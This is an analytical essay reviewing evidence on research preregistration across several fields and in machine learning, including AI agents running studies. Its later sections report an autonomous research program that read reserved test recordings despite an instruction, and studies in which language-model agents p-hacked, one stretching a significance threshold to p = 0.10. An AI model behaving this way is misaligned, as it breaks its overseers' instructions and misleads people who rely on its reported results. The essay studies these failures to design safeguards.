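The first clinical trial registries date from the 1960s and were meant to help doctors recruit patients, according to *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (Maziarz, 2026). Reformers later realised that a public list of trials would also show which ones had never reported a result. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if a drug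 succeeded in half of 100 trials, the journals would show 49 successes and 24 failures.

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Within a few years, many leading medical journals also required registration for publication.

Psychologists took up preregistration after 2011, when a leading journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show people sensing future events. As Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration*, Bem's methods resembled those of much mainstream psychology, so critics suspected that other findings in the field were just as unreliable. Some of the first preregistered psychology studies appeared on a public registry in 2012.

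In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for 49% of the papers. This figure shows how much room there was for improvement, but not whether preregistration has helped.

Uptake of preregistration still varies widely. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found a preregistration for 10% of 2,006 sports-science papers from 2024. They cite a figure of 40% for randomised trials published in 15 economics journals in 2021.

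Researchers use the word "preregistration" for commitments of very different strength:

- Bare registration records that a study exists and what it is about. It often names the main outcome too, although Maziarz notes that ClinicalTrials.gov didn't ask for one at first.
- An analysis plan also fixes how the researchers will process the data, which tests they will run and what result will count as support.
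- A Registered Report adds a commitment from a journal. Reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and if they approve it, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can add exploratory analyses at the end, but can make only minor changes to the plan itself, with the editor's permission. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

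Registration alone can reveal studies that were never published, but it leaves researchers free to try several analyses and report the best one. A detailed analysis plan restricts that freedom. A Registered Report also stops the journal from favouring positive results.

### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

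Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers measured many outcomes and presented the most successful one as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular outcome showed a significant benefit. If those researchers had been free to choose their main result afterward, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or about half, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

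Some other explanations for the drop in positive results don't fit the data. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials weren't more likely to compare a treatment with an existing drug. The earlier trials did more often measure something short of illness or death, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery (about 16 trials, compared with four of the later ones). But among the trials that counted illness or death, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

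Other explanations are harder to dismiss because other things changed when registration began. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes further. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The dates also make it unlikely that the registry explains the whole change. At least 12 of the 25 later trials were funded before the 1997 law created it, so their researchers registered them before publishing but after designing them. If anything held these researchers to one main outcome, it may have been the institute's oversight as much as the registry. Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't show that registration caused the change.

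Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoid confounding by date, but their results are mixed. Wiseman and Watt describe three such comparisons. Two found that unregistered trials reported larger effects, and the third found no difference in outcomes.

### Registered Reports in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

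The 96% would be suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses in a field are true, that studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, and that they find a false one 5% of the time. The share of positive results should then be:

0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of results would be positive. Few psychology studies have enough participants to detect true effects much more often than that. Many negative results must therefore have disappeared, either because researchers reanalysed the data until they got a positive result or because nobody published them. The formula gives a positive share of 44% when about half of the hypotheses are true.

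The format probably doesn't explain the whole 52-point gap, because researchers choose when to use it. In *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, on PLOS Blogs, Hilda Bastian reports an argument that Anne Scheel made at a 2024 Royal Society workshop. A researcher with an unspectacular result gains from guaranteed publication, but one with a spectacular result might have placed it in a more prestigious journal that doesn't offer Registered Reports. Researchers who doubt their hypothesis therefore have more reason to choose the format. It also suits replications, which often fail. Both tendencies would lower *t* among Registered Reports, which would reduce the share of positive results even if research practice didn't change.

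Matching similar papers removes some of these differences. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and still found that fewer of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports were supported. But matching can't control for what researchers expected to find, and O'Mahony leaves the cause open.

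Worse research doesn't seem to explain why Registered Reports have fewer positive results than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

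### Parapsychology as a null experiment

In most fields nobody knows the true value of *t*, so it is hard to tell whether a lower rate of positive results is closer to the truth. Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is an exception because most scientists believe these abilities don't exist. If they are right, *t* is zero, and studies of any size should support about 5% of hypotheses. Any excess comes from how people do the research. The field is therefore a null experiment on research practice, just as the scans of resting volunteers were a null experiment on brain-imaging software.

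Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened in 2012. By late 2025, 38 of its confirmatory studies had posted results, which supported 16 of the 100 hypotheses tested. Over the same period, in the journals that published the registered work, 71 papers without preregistration tested 204 hypotheses and found support for 95, or 46.6%. The contrast is smaller when counted by experiment, with 33% of the registered experiments supporting at least one hypothesis, compared with 63% of the others.

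If the two groups were otherwise alike, the registry removed about three-quarters of the excess over 5%. The registered studies still found support three times as often as expected by chance. Missing results can't fully explain this, because the rate would still be about 12% even if the 15 confirmatory studies without posted results had each tested a typical number of hypotheses and supported none. Wiseman and Watt mention that preregistered experiments can still suffer from poor randomisation and sensory leakage, where participants pick up the answer through their ordinary senses.

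The gap between 16% and 46.6% may also be due as much to unpublished failures as to flexible analysis, because the registry shows results whether or not a journal publishes them, while the unregistered studies had all been published. Caution is also warranted because Watt runs the registry, researchers chose whether to use it, and the analysis was exploratory.

An older scheme produced similar results, however. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran a forerunner of Registered Reports. Wiseman, Watt and a colleague found that 8.4% of the results in these reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers. The lower figure is not far above the 5% expected by chance.

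### Registration that changed little

Ordinary preregistration in psychology has a weaker record. One comparison excluded Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics from the same year. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

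This is evidence against a large benefit, but it leaves room for a modest one. The 99% confidence interval for the difference in the share of positive results runs from roughly 13 points lower with preregistration to 11 points higher. The researchers also counted results differently in the two groups. They counted the hypotheses in the plan for preregistered studies, but nearly every test in the results section for ordinary ones, because they couldn't reliably tell which of those hypotheses mattered most. That probably lowered the share of positive results for ordinary studies, since the share is 79% to 96% in comparisons that count only each paper's main hypothesis. Counting both groups the same way might have shown some difference.

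In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that the results fully supported the hypothesis in 61 of 134 preregistered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). They call this difference negligible. That seems too dismissive, because results that clearly failed to support the hypothesis were almost twice as common in the preregistered papers (28% against 15%).

In economics, the benefit seems to depend on how much detail researchers write down in advance. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. P-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant, tends to make results pile up just past the significance threshold. The results of registered trials looked much like those of unregistered ones, but the study found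 significantly less p-hacking among registered trials that had a complete analysis plan. Many registrations had no such plan, or had too little detail to restrict how researchers analysed the data.

Economists who write complete plans may be more careful than their colleagues. But if that were the whole explanation, we might expect some benefit among those who registered without a complete plan, and Brodeur and colleagues found none.

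### Departing from the plan

Even a detailed plan has little effect if researchers ignore it and nobody checks. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 published meta-analyses with their registered plans. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, which requires many choices about what to include and how to weigh it. The plans covered a median of 13 out of 23 important decisions. All 100 papers departed from their plans, with a median of nine deviations, eight of them undisclosed.

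These figures overstate how far the authors departed from their plans. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted it as a deviation when a paper described a decision that its plan had never mentioned. For example, only 37 plans explained how the authors would check for publication bias, and most deviations on that point came from papers that supplied the missing explanation. Others were real changes, such as when one team dropped one of its three planned checks and added a new one. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues didn't examine whether the deviations altered the papers' conclusions.

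The problem also occurs outside meta-analyses. Bastian describes a review of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three had either followed their plans completely or disclosed every departure. Fourteen included analyses that weren't in the plan, and only three of those disclosed this. Among the preregistered sports-science papers with a hypothesis, 69% had registered a different one or none. Wiseman and Watt cite a finding that even in medicine, which has long used registration, about a third of registered trials publish a different main outcome from the one they registered.

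A departure from the plan can improve a study, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. If the authors disclose the change, readers can judge whether the reason is good. Otherwise, readers may trust the result more than they should, because they take "preregistered" to mean that the authors followed the plan. The registered plan still lets others catch the change later, as Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues did. Nobody can check for such changes in the 73% of psychology meta-analyses from 2021 that had no accessible plan.

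### Does it matter when someone wrote the test down?

Some critics object to preregistration in principle, because it seems odd that the date of a document should make a finding more credible when the data and the test are the same. Suppose two alignment teams run the same test on the same data, and both find that new training reduced misbehaviour in scenarios where the model uses software tools. One team had named those scenarios in its plan, and the other chose them after seeing the results. On this view, the two findings should be equally credible.

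Chris Donkin made this objection at the Royal Society workshop. Bastian reports him arguing that "I said it beforehand" is just as arbitrary a reason for choosing an analysis as a small p-value. Maziarz describes a related view, held by Szollosi and colleagues, that credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomena. If a good theory implies that the training should work only where the model uses tools, then testing those scenarios makes sense regardless of when the team thought of it.

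Bastian replies that choosing an analysis by its p-value isn't arbitrary, because it pushes results in one direction. The date matters because readers learn from it how the team chose its test. If the second team could have picked any of ten groups of scenarios, each with an independent 5% chance of showing a false effect, it had a 40% chance of finding at least one false effect, compared with the first team's 5%. These possible choices are Gelman and Loken's forking paths, and a finished paper doesn't show how many there were.

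The reply doesn't show that preregistration is necessary. The second team could publish the results for all ten groups, and readers could then correct for the number of tests. Maziarz notes that Lakens, who defends preregistration, accepts that researchers can prevent bias in other ways. A preregistered plan helps outsiders check for that bias.

Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, argues that a plan helps readers judge how demanding a test was only if researchers aren't allowed to deviate from it. That seems too strict, since readers can take disclosed deviations into account, but it is a fair complaint about the many deviations that go unreported. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin also points to work by Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), who say reformers have taken for granted that researchers misremember their own predictions once they know the results. If this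 bias turns out to be weak, one common argument for preregistration will fail, but the argument from forking paths will still hold because it applies even to researchers with perfect memories.

Maziarz's own objection concerns whole fields. If 20 teams each preregister a test of a treatment that does nothing, one of them should find a significant effect by chance. Journals also reward novelty, so teams have a reason to register whichever design seems likely to contradict earlier work. A drug company could choose a sugar pill as its placebo instead of one that mimics the drug's side effects, which might make the drug look better. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and even the most detailed plan doesn't prevent it. Registration does at least let readers find the 19 studies that found no effect, but only in fields where nearly everyone registers, such as clinical trials.

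### Which features seem to matter

The comparisons differ mainly in how much outside scrutiny the plans received:

| Field | Type of preregistration | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 193 matched pairs | Ordinary registry | 69% | 68% |
| Sports science | Ordinary registry | 46% | 57% |
| Parapsychology, 2012–2025 | Reviewed, permanent registry | 16% | 47% |
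| Parapsychology, 1976–1992 | Forerunner of Registered Reports | 8% | 28% |
| Psychology, first hypothesis only | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |

These studies counted hypotheses in different ways, so the exact sizes of the gaps aren't comparable. But the large gaps all come from schemes in which someone other than the author controlled part of the process. Wiseman and Watt suggest that ordinary registries achieve less because nobody examines the plans closely and researchers can easily hide a study that didn't work. At the Edinburgh registry, administrators check each confirmatory plan for omissions and have asked for changes to almost every one. Once testing begins, researchers can't alter or withdraw the plan.

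Preregistration doesn't seem to need a guarantee of publication, since the Edinburgh registry offers none. The registry makes every plan public and invites researchers to post their results, which may serve much the same purpose. Detailed plans also seem to help apart from any effect of review, because Brodeur and colleagues found less p-hacking in studies with complete plans, though no journal had promised to publish the results.

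Separating these features properly would require experiments that randomly assign researchers to different kinds of preregistration. Experiments like this are rare for such reforms. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) found 105 studies of measures to make research more open or reproducible, of which only five were randomised.

Outside review also takes time, which may be why ordinary registries are more common. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a group of academics that launched in 2021, reviews plans independently of any journal. It books reviewers before the plan is finished, to cut the wait from months to days. About three dozen journals have agreed to accept papers it approves.

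Writing a plan may help researchers notice that their study is too small while they can still enlarge it, even if nobody else reads the plan. Many registration forms ask for a calculation of how many participants the study needs. In the comparison of 193 pairs, 55% of the preregistered studies included this calculation, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 instead of 116. Some of the difference is probably due to the kind of researcher who chooses to preregister.

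## How is preregistration done in machine learning, and does it hold?

Machine learning researchers began with the strictest form of preregistration, a version of the Registered Report. In 2019, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?* (Henriques, Albanie and Bertinetto) invited experiment plans for a workshop at ICCV, a large computer vision conference. Authors had until 20 July to describe an experiment without running it, then ran the experiments between 10 August and 26 October. The organisers promised to welcome negative results. VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, a bibliographic index, lists seven papers from the workshop.

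A larger trial followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains the organisers' complaint that researchers get published for beating the best existing score, so they leave out ideas that failed, and other groups waste time on the same ideas. Authors therefore submitted an otherwise ordinary paper without results. They had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that their idea deserved a test, and reviewers judged that argument and the experimental design. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers on subjects from hand poses to Atari games.

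*The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) reported several requests for a repeat, and a second edition took place in December 2021, with a panel on the 2020 authors' experience. The workshop doesn't seem to have continued after that. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) mentions only these two NeurIPS editions, calls them small initiatives with few submissions, and notes that AI venues don't require preregistration. In other sciences, the schemes with outside review of plans had the largest drops in positive results, so machine learning researchers tried the most promising form of preregistration and apparently let it lapse.

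### Two forms and six students

One obstacle is finding qualified reviewers for every plan. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter version of preregistration that needs only a time stamp.

Someone building a predictive model normally fits it to one part of the data, uses a second part to choose between versions, and tests the chosen version once on a third part. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but the researcher can still redefine the problem until the result looks good. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because hardly any posts do, while one that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could try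 both and report only the first.

Their template has two forms. Before any training, researchers use the first to fix the question, the outcome, the features, the treatment of the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they use the second to report the model's settings, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

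Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use the forms to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students wrote down options they might try and had to be reminded to choose one. One decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but stuck to the registered method. When the interviewers asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected, three of the six described changing the model and going back to the test data, which the second form is supposed to prevent. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating their registration.

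Six students answering a hypothetical question can't show how common this is, and no comparison group worked without the forms. But the students had filled in the forms within about the previous hour, with a researcher there to explain them. If half of them still missed the point, a form alone probably won't change much.

### Thirty choices in one experiment

Researchers in predictive modelling can lock away a test set, but Vaccaro points out that experiments on the behaviour of AI agents usually have none, because researchers write the prompts for the experiment and the experiment is itself the evaluation. She lists about 30 choices that researchers make in such experiments. Many have counterparts in psychology, such as which participants to exclude, but others are specific to AI agents. For example, a researcher can give the agent more tokens to think with in one condition than in another,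 clear its memory between trials, change its tools, put an instruction in the system message instead of the user's message, or retry a failed response until it succeeds.

Even a routine choice on this list can reverse a result. Suppose the team with 200 scenarios finds that the untrained model misbehaves in 40 and refuses to continue in 20. After training, it misbehaves in 30 and refuses in 80. If the team counts refusals as good behaviour, misbehaviour has fallen from 20% to 15%. If it excludes them, misbehaviour has risen from 22% (40 of 180) to 25% (30 of 120). Both rules are defensible, and a team that chooses after seeing the data will be tempted to pick the one that shows improvement.

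Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, to demonstrate the general problem. She tested language models for it under 2,430 specifications, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore choose a specification that shows strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. They could even pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

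The range exaggerates how far a careful researcher could shift the result by choosing a specification. Each specification uses a single question, while a normal study would average over several. Averaging over all five questions would leave 486 specifications, and their results would probably differ less. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences among the nine models. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

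Her template asks researchers to fix the following before collecting data:

- the exact version of each model and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without renaming it
- every prompt, word for word
- the token limits, the retry policy, and the treatment of refused or malformed responses
- the version and instructions of any model that acts as judge
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and models the researchers tried first and whether the results influenced their hypotheses
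- rules for any later stage that depends on an earlier one, for example that if pilot accuracy is above 90%, the researchers will switch to harder questions from a reserve set.

Researchers who want to show that a finding is general can preregister a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results, as long as they report every result.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

Horton and colleagues (2023), who use language models as simulated participants in economic experiments, doubt that preregistering such experiments is worthwhile. As Vaccaro describes their argument, preregistration works for human experiments because the expense already discourages researchers from trying one version after another. Horton and colleagues find it hard to see what a registered plan would add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

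Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, that if cost no longer discourages the search, something else must. She compares such experiments with meta-analyses, which researchers can also redo many times at almost no cost, and for which registries are now widely endorsed. The comparison is better evidence that registration is needed than that it works, because Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found that registered meta-analyses routinely depart from their plans.

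For Vaccaro, the harder problem is that a researcher can run an experiment before registering it. In her template, she tries to prevent this by asking researchers for their pilot history and a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun. She concedes that researchers can still lie, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that ordinary preregistration can't protect research that relies on a language model, because researchers can always try the model first. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead. This works because nobody can have seen results from a model that doesn't exist yet, but the researcher has to wait, and a result about next year's model doesn't show how this year's behaves. An alignment team could get some of the same protection sooner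 by registering its analysis and then having someone else write 200 new scenarios.

Another objection is that publishing code is a better safeguard, since anyone can check an inexpensive experiment by rerunning it. Vaccaro replies that open code lets others reproduce the reported analysis but doesn't show which analyses the author tried and abandoned. Others could look for those by varying the prompts and models themselves, but reviewers with deadlines rarely will.

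There is some evidence that checking the finished report isn't enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned different personas explored different sets of analyses for the same questions. Many of the resulting reports passed a methodological review even though the agents had been selective.

Still, the objection is stronger than Vaccaro allows. If an outsider reruns the experiment with hundreds of reasonable variants and the finding holds in nearly all of them, it hardly matters how many the author tried first. Such checks were never possible in psychology, but they are possible when experiments are cheap to run. Preregistration matters most for findings that hold under only some settings and for papers that nobody will rerun.

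### Plans locked with a hash

Hofman and colleagues suggested that researchers could commit their preregistration forms to the repository that holds their code. Several papers posted in 2026 on arXiv, which does not require peer review, used a similar but more elaborate process. Their authors fixed numerical criteria before collecting data, wrote down what would follow if a criterion failed, and dated every later amendment. The next four examples each have a single author, and none mentions an outside reviewer for the plan.

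*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studies a small language model trained to answer questions about cause and effect. Some problems contain a misleading correlation, and the model follows it even though a probe can read the correct structure from its activations. Xun wanted to find where the model represents this structure and get the model to use it. Before each measurement, Xun hashed a file containing the thresholds, the test sets, and the sentences to publish for each possible outcome.

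The study failed all three gates in its first stage. The first required a measurable effect on behaviour in at least 25 of 50 problems, but only 11 showed one. The second required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the model's representations of two kinds of evidence, but the scores were below 0.07. The third tested whether a probe would still work on unfamiliar types of problem. On the worst type it scored 0.366, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

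After these failures, Xun continued the project but switched from reading the activations to changing them. Copying in activations from a corrected version of the same problem restored 89% of the desired change in behaviour, so the project passed its next gate. Xun then built a system to make the correction automatically, with a detector to decide when the model needed it. The detector fired on none of the 2,400 answers that needed correcting and on about 7% of those that didn't.

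That left open whether the correction itself would have worked. Xun registered an amendment, removed the detector and tried again. The model's bias towards the misleading answer fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still above the threshold of 0.08. Under the amendment, this result ruled out a planned follow-up experiment, and Xun didn't run it, so this was the only gate in the study that worked as a kill criterion.

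Xun at first misinterpreted the result, even though the verdict had been fixed in advance. In the first log entry after the detector test, Xun recorded that the correction had disturbed the model's behaviour without improving it. Xun then discovered from the records of individual answers that the correction had never been applied. The preregistered verdict, that the method had not changed behaviour as intended, was true under either explanation.

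Writing conclusions in advance can also commit a researcher to an overstatement. Xun's prewritten conclusion for the final outcome is that the whole family of linear corrections at that site is inadequate. The experiment tested two correction strengths, and the bias was still falling at the higher one, although the model's answers also tracked the true effects less closely.

A second study, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), shows how mechanical such rules can be. It examines how a model's internal representations develop during training. Its two main hypotheses were both indeterminate, so the plan barred any claim to have found a law. For one hypothesis, three of the six model sizes counted in favour and three were undecided, which fell short of the majority the rule required. One of the three in favour counted because its confidence interval ended 0.0000000000058 below zero, but the verdict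 would have been the same without it.

### Declaring the null worth publishing

Researchers usually have a reason to prefer a positive result. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to counter this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a study of whether models consult their moral knowledge when they refuse a harmful request. The preregistered plan described the null outcome, little overlap between the refusal decision and moral content, as the more publishable one, and set how far the overlap had to exceed that of random directions to count. Reblitz-Richardson committed the plan to a public repository before computing any of the directions, and dated each later change before redoing the calculation it affected.

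The overlap test came out null. But an author who has declared a null result more interesting has a reason to accept one too easily, and an insensitive measure will always produce one. The study ran into this problem because its overlap measure, as described earlier, scored known moral directions below chance at the point of decision. Reblitz-Richardson marked the measure as invalid there and compared the directions in another way. A positive control is therefore even more important when the author would welcome a null result.

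The plan also did not make the study large enough. The study's central claim is that refusal in one model draws on a narrower range of moral content than moral judgement does. One direct measure of that difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, based on 42 pairs of requests. According to the plan's power calculation, the study needed about 140 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson instead bases the claim on a pattern in the results. As the researchers added more moral content, its effect on judgement kept growing while its effect on refusal levelled off.

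### A threshold that caught nothing

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested how a change to a model's weights affects its decisions under uncertainty. Only one of the three main hypotheses in the plan held as registered.

The second hypothesis concerned decisions in which a model stated a confidence of 0.45 or less. These made up at most 0.2% of decisions in each of the four models, too few for a meaningful comparison. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a threshold of 0.60 instead, and in one pair of models the effect went in the opposite direction to the prediction. The third hypothesis depended on a list of words that express doubt. The plan required a file containing this list before the run, but Fafuła compiled it only afterwards.

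The study also had a gate, which allowed the second half to go ahead only if the first half showed an effect. Fafuła judged this on data that included a run later discarded because of a formatting fault in the prompts. The replacement data also passed the gate, so the mistake did not change the decision.

Fafuła disclosed all of this and relabelled the affected analyses as exploratory, which is more than most preregistered work in psychology does. Both main failures were easy to prevent. Running the unmodified models first, as a null experiment requires, would have shown that the 0.45 threshold caught nothing. A few lines of code could have stopped the run from starting while the word list was missing.

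### What a hash proves

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was made, but someone other than the author has to record the date to show when that was. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes this as the purpose of registry sites, whose time stamps serve as evidence that researchers made their decisions before the study. An author who keeps the log private until publication could rebuild all of it just before then. Dates in a code repository are only slightly better evidence, because they normally come from the author's own computer unless the hosting service has recorded the upload separately. The choice of hash function also matters, because with an old one like MD5, which Xun used, it is possible to construct two different files with the same hash.

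Even a perfect time stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. It can't rule out that the results already existed. A researcher could run an experiment, write a plan that predicts the outcome, register the plan and then run the experiment again, and every hash and date would be genuine. Doing this with human participants would take months and a second budget, but with a language model it might take an afternoon.

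A hash also hides the plan until the author reveals it. This protects ideas from competitors, but it allows an author to hash two plans with opposite predictions and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true. If both plans were on a public registry, readers could find the other one.

Researchers can get around the first limitation only by using data that could not have existed when they registered, such as a newly released model or newly written scenarios. Drawing the random seed from a public source, such as a lottery result, after registration is a weaker safeguard. It proves that the final run came after the plan, but the researchers could still have learned what to expect from earlier runs with other seeds.

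### When an AI agent does the research

AI agents can now design, run and write up a study with little supervision, so the plan has to constrain software that writes its own code. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case where the plan failed to do this. Meiklejohn had an autonomous program work on recognising songs in live recordings of the band Goose. In the first attempt, the program let the same performance appear in both the training and the test data, despite an instruction to keep them separate. Correcting this lowered the reported scores but left some useful signal. Meiklejohn ended the attempt later, after the program's method for detecting improvised passages failed an audit.

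For the second attempt, a written method reserved five songs (25 recordings) for one final test. The program opened 22 of those recordings, covering four of the songs, while it was still developing its approach. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them. The program's code also divided up each recording in a crude way that the method banned. Meanwhile, the program produced coherent reports, figures and two draft blog posts.

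Meiklejohn concludes that an instruction in ordinary language can describe a safeguard but can't enforce it. The reserved recordings should have been inaccessible until their release was logged, and the run should have halted when the code contradicted the method.

*Below the Measurement Floor* (Kantamneni, 2026) reports a preregistration that held. A lab of AI agents running on one laptop spent about a month comparing a standard language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The plan named four possible verdicts, with a paper title for each, and set a minimum score below which a benchmark would not count. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the minimum was 27%, and the best of the 12 models scored 23.2%. All 12 missed the minimum on every benchmark that could be scored, so the lab published the verdict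 planned for that case, that the comparison was below the measurement floor. The lab amended the plan twice, once because a planned scoring measure didn't exist in the evaluation software, but did not change the minimum scores or the decision rule.

The lab published this account itself, and its own agents carried out the review. Slightly larger models from the same lab had scored just above the MMLU minimum, so the plan wasn't unreasonable. But the lab could have found the problem by training and scoring one model of the planned size before training the other eleven.

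Two anecdotes can't show how often AI agents keep to a registered plan, but there is better evidence on what happens when software enforces one. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave 11 language models data from simulated experiments in which the treatment did nothing. Each model had ten rounds to search for an adjustment to the analysis, saw the p-value each time, and then reported whether the effect was significant. The models were not asked for a positive result. When they could search the complete data, they reported false effects in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the nominal 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. With 240 experiments per model, most of that range is compatible with 5%.

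The researchers then reran the analyses that the models had proposed under the stricter procedure, this time on the complete data, and picked the most significant. The false positive rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The stricter procedure had therefore worked by imposing an order of events that the models could not change, rather than by making them more careful.

*CONFIRM* (2026) builds the same idea into software for brain-imaging research. An agent turns a question into a detailed plan, and the software hashes the plan before anyone reads the outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and supplies every number, and five automatic checks determine whether the agent may report the claim as supported.

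Those final checks matter because an agent can distort the conclusion without changing the numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to look for a defensible analysis that best matched a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of significant estimates in the favoured direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. The first agent's verdict did change, and in one run it stretched the significance threshold to make use of a result with p = 0.10. These results are milder than the findings cited in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, which show that AI scientists often p-hack without being told to. Either way, a plan for an AI agent should fix both the analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict from its results.

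An AI agent also makes it harder to establish that nobody had seen the data. One example plan in *CONFIRM* concerns the shrinking of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, which researchers have studied for decades. A language model was probably trained on many of their papers, and may be able to predict roughly what a well-known dataset will show before it writes the plan.

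## Do stopping rules save effort or end good research too early?

A registered plan can fix how one experiment is analyzed and judged, but the team can still start another on the same idea the next week. Dropping the idea is a decision about where the team's time would do the most good. The best-documented case in interpretability is Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had published no criterion for dropping the work, but it compared SAEs with a simple baseline and explained how the result affected its plans.

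### The test on harmful requests

The team had invested heavily in SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's "true" features to compare with the ones an SAE finds. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about and where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals).

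They expected SAEs to generalise better. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE features. If SAE features represent real concepts, such as danger or violence, a sparse probe should select the relevant ones and work better on unfamiliar requests.

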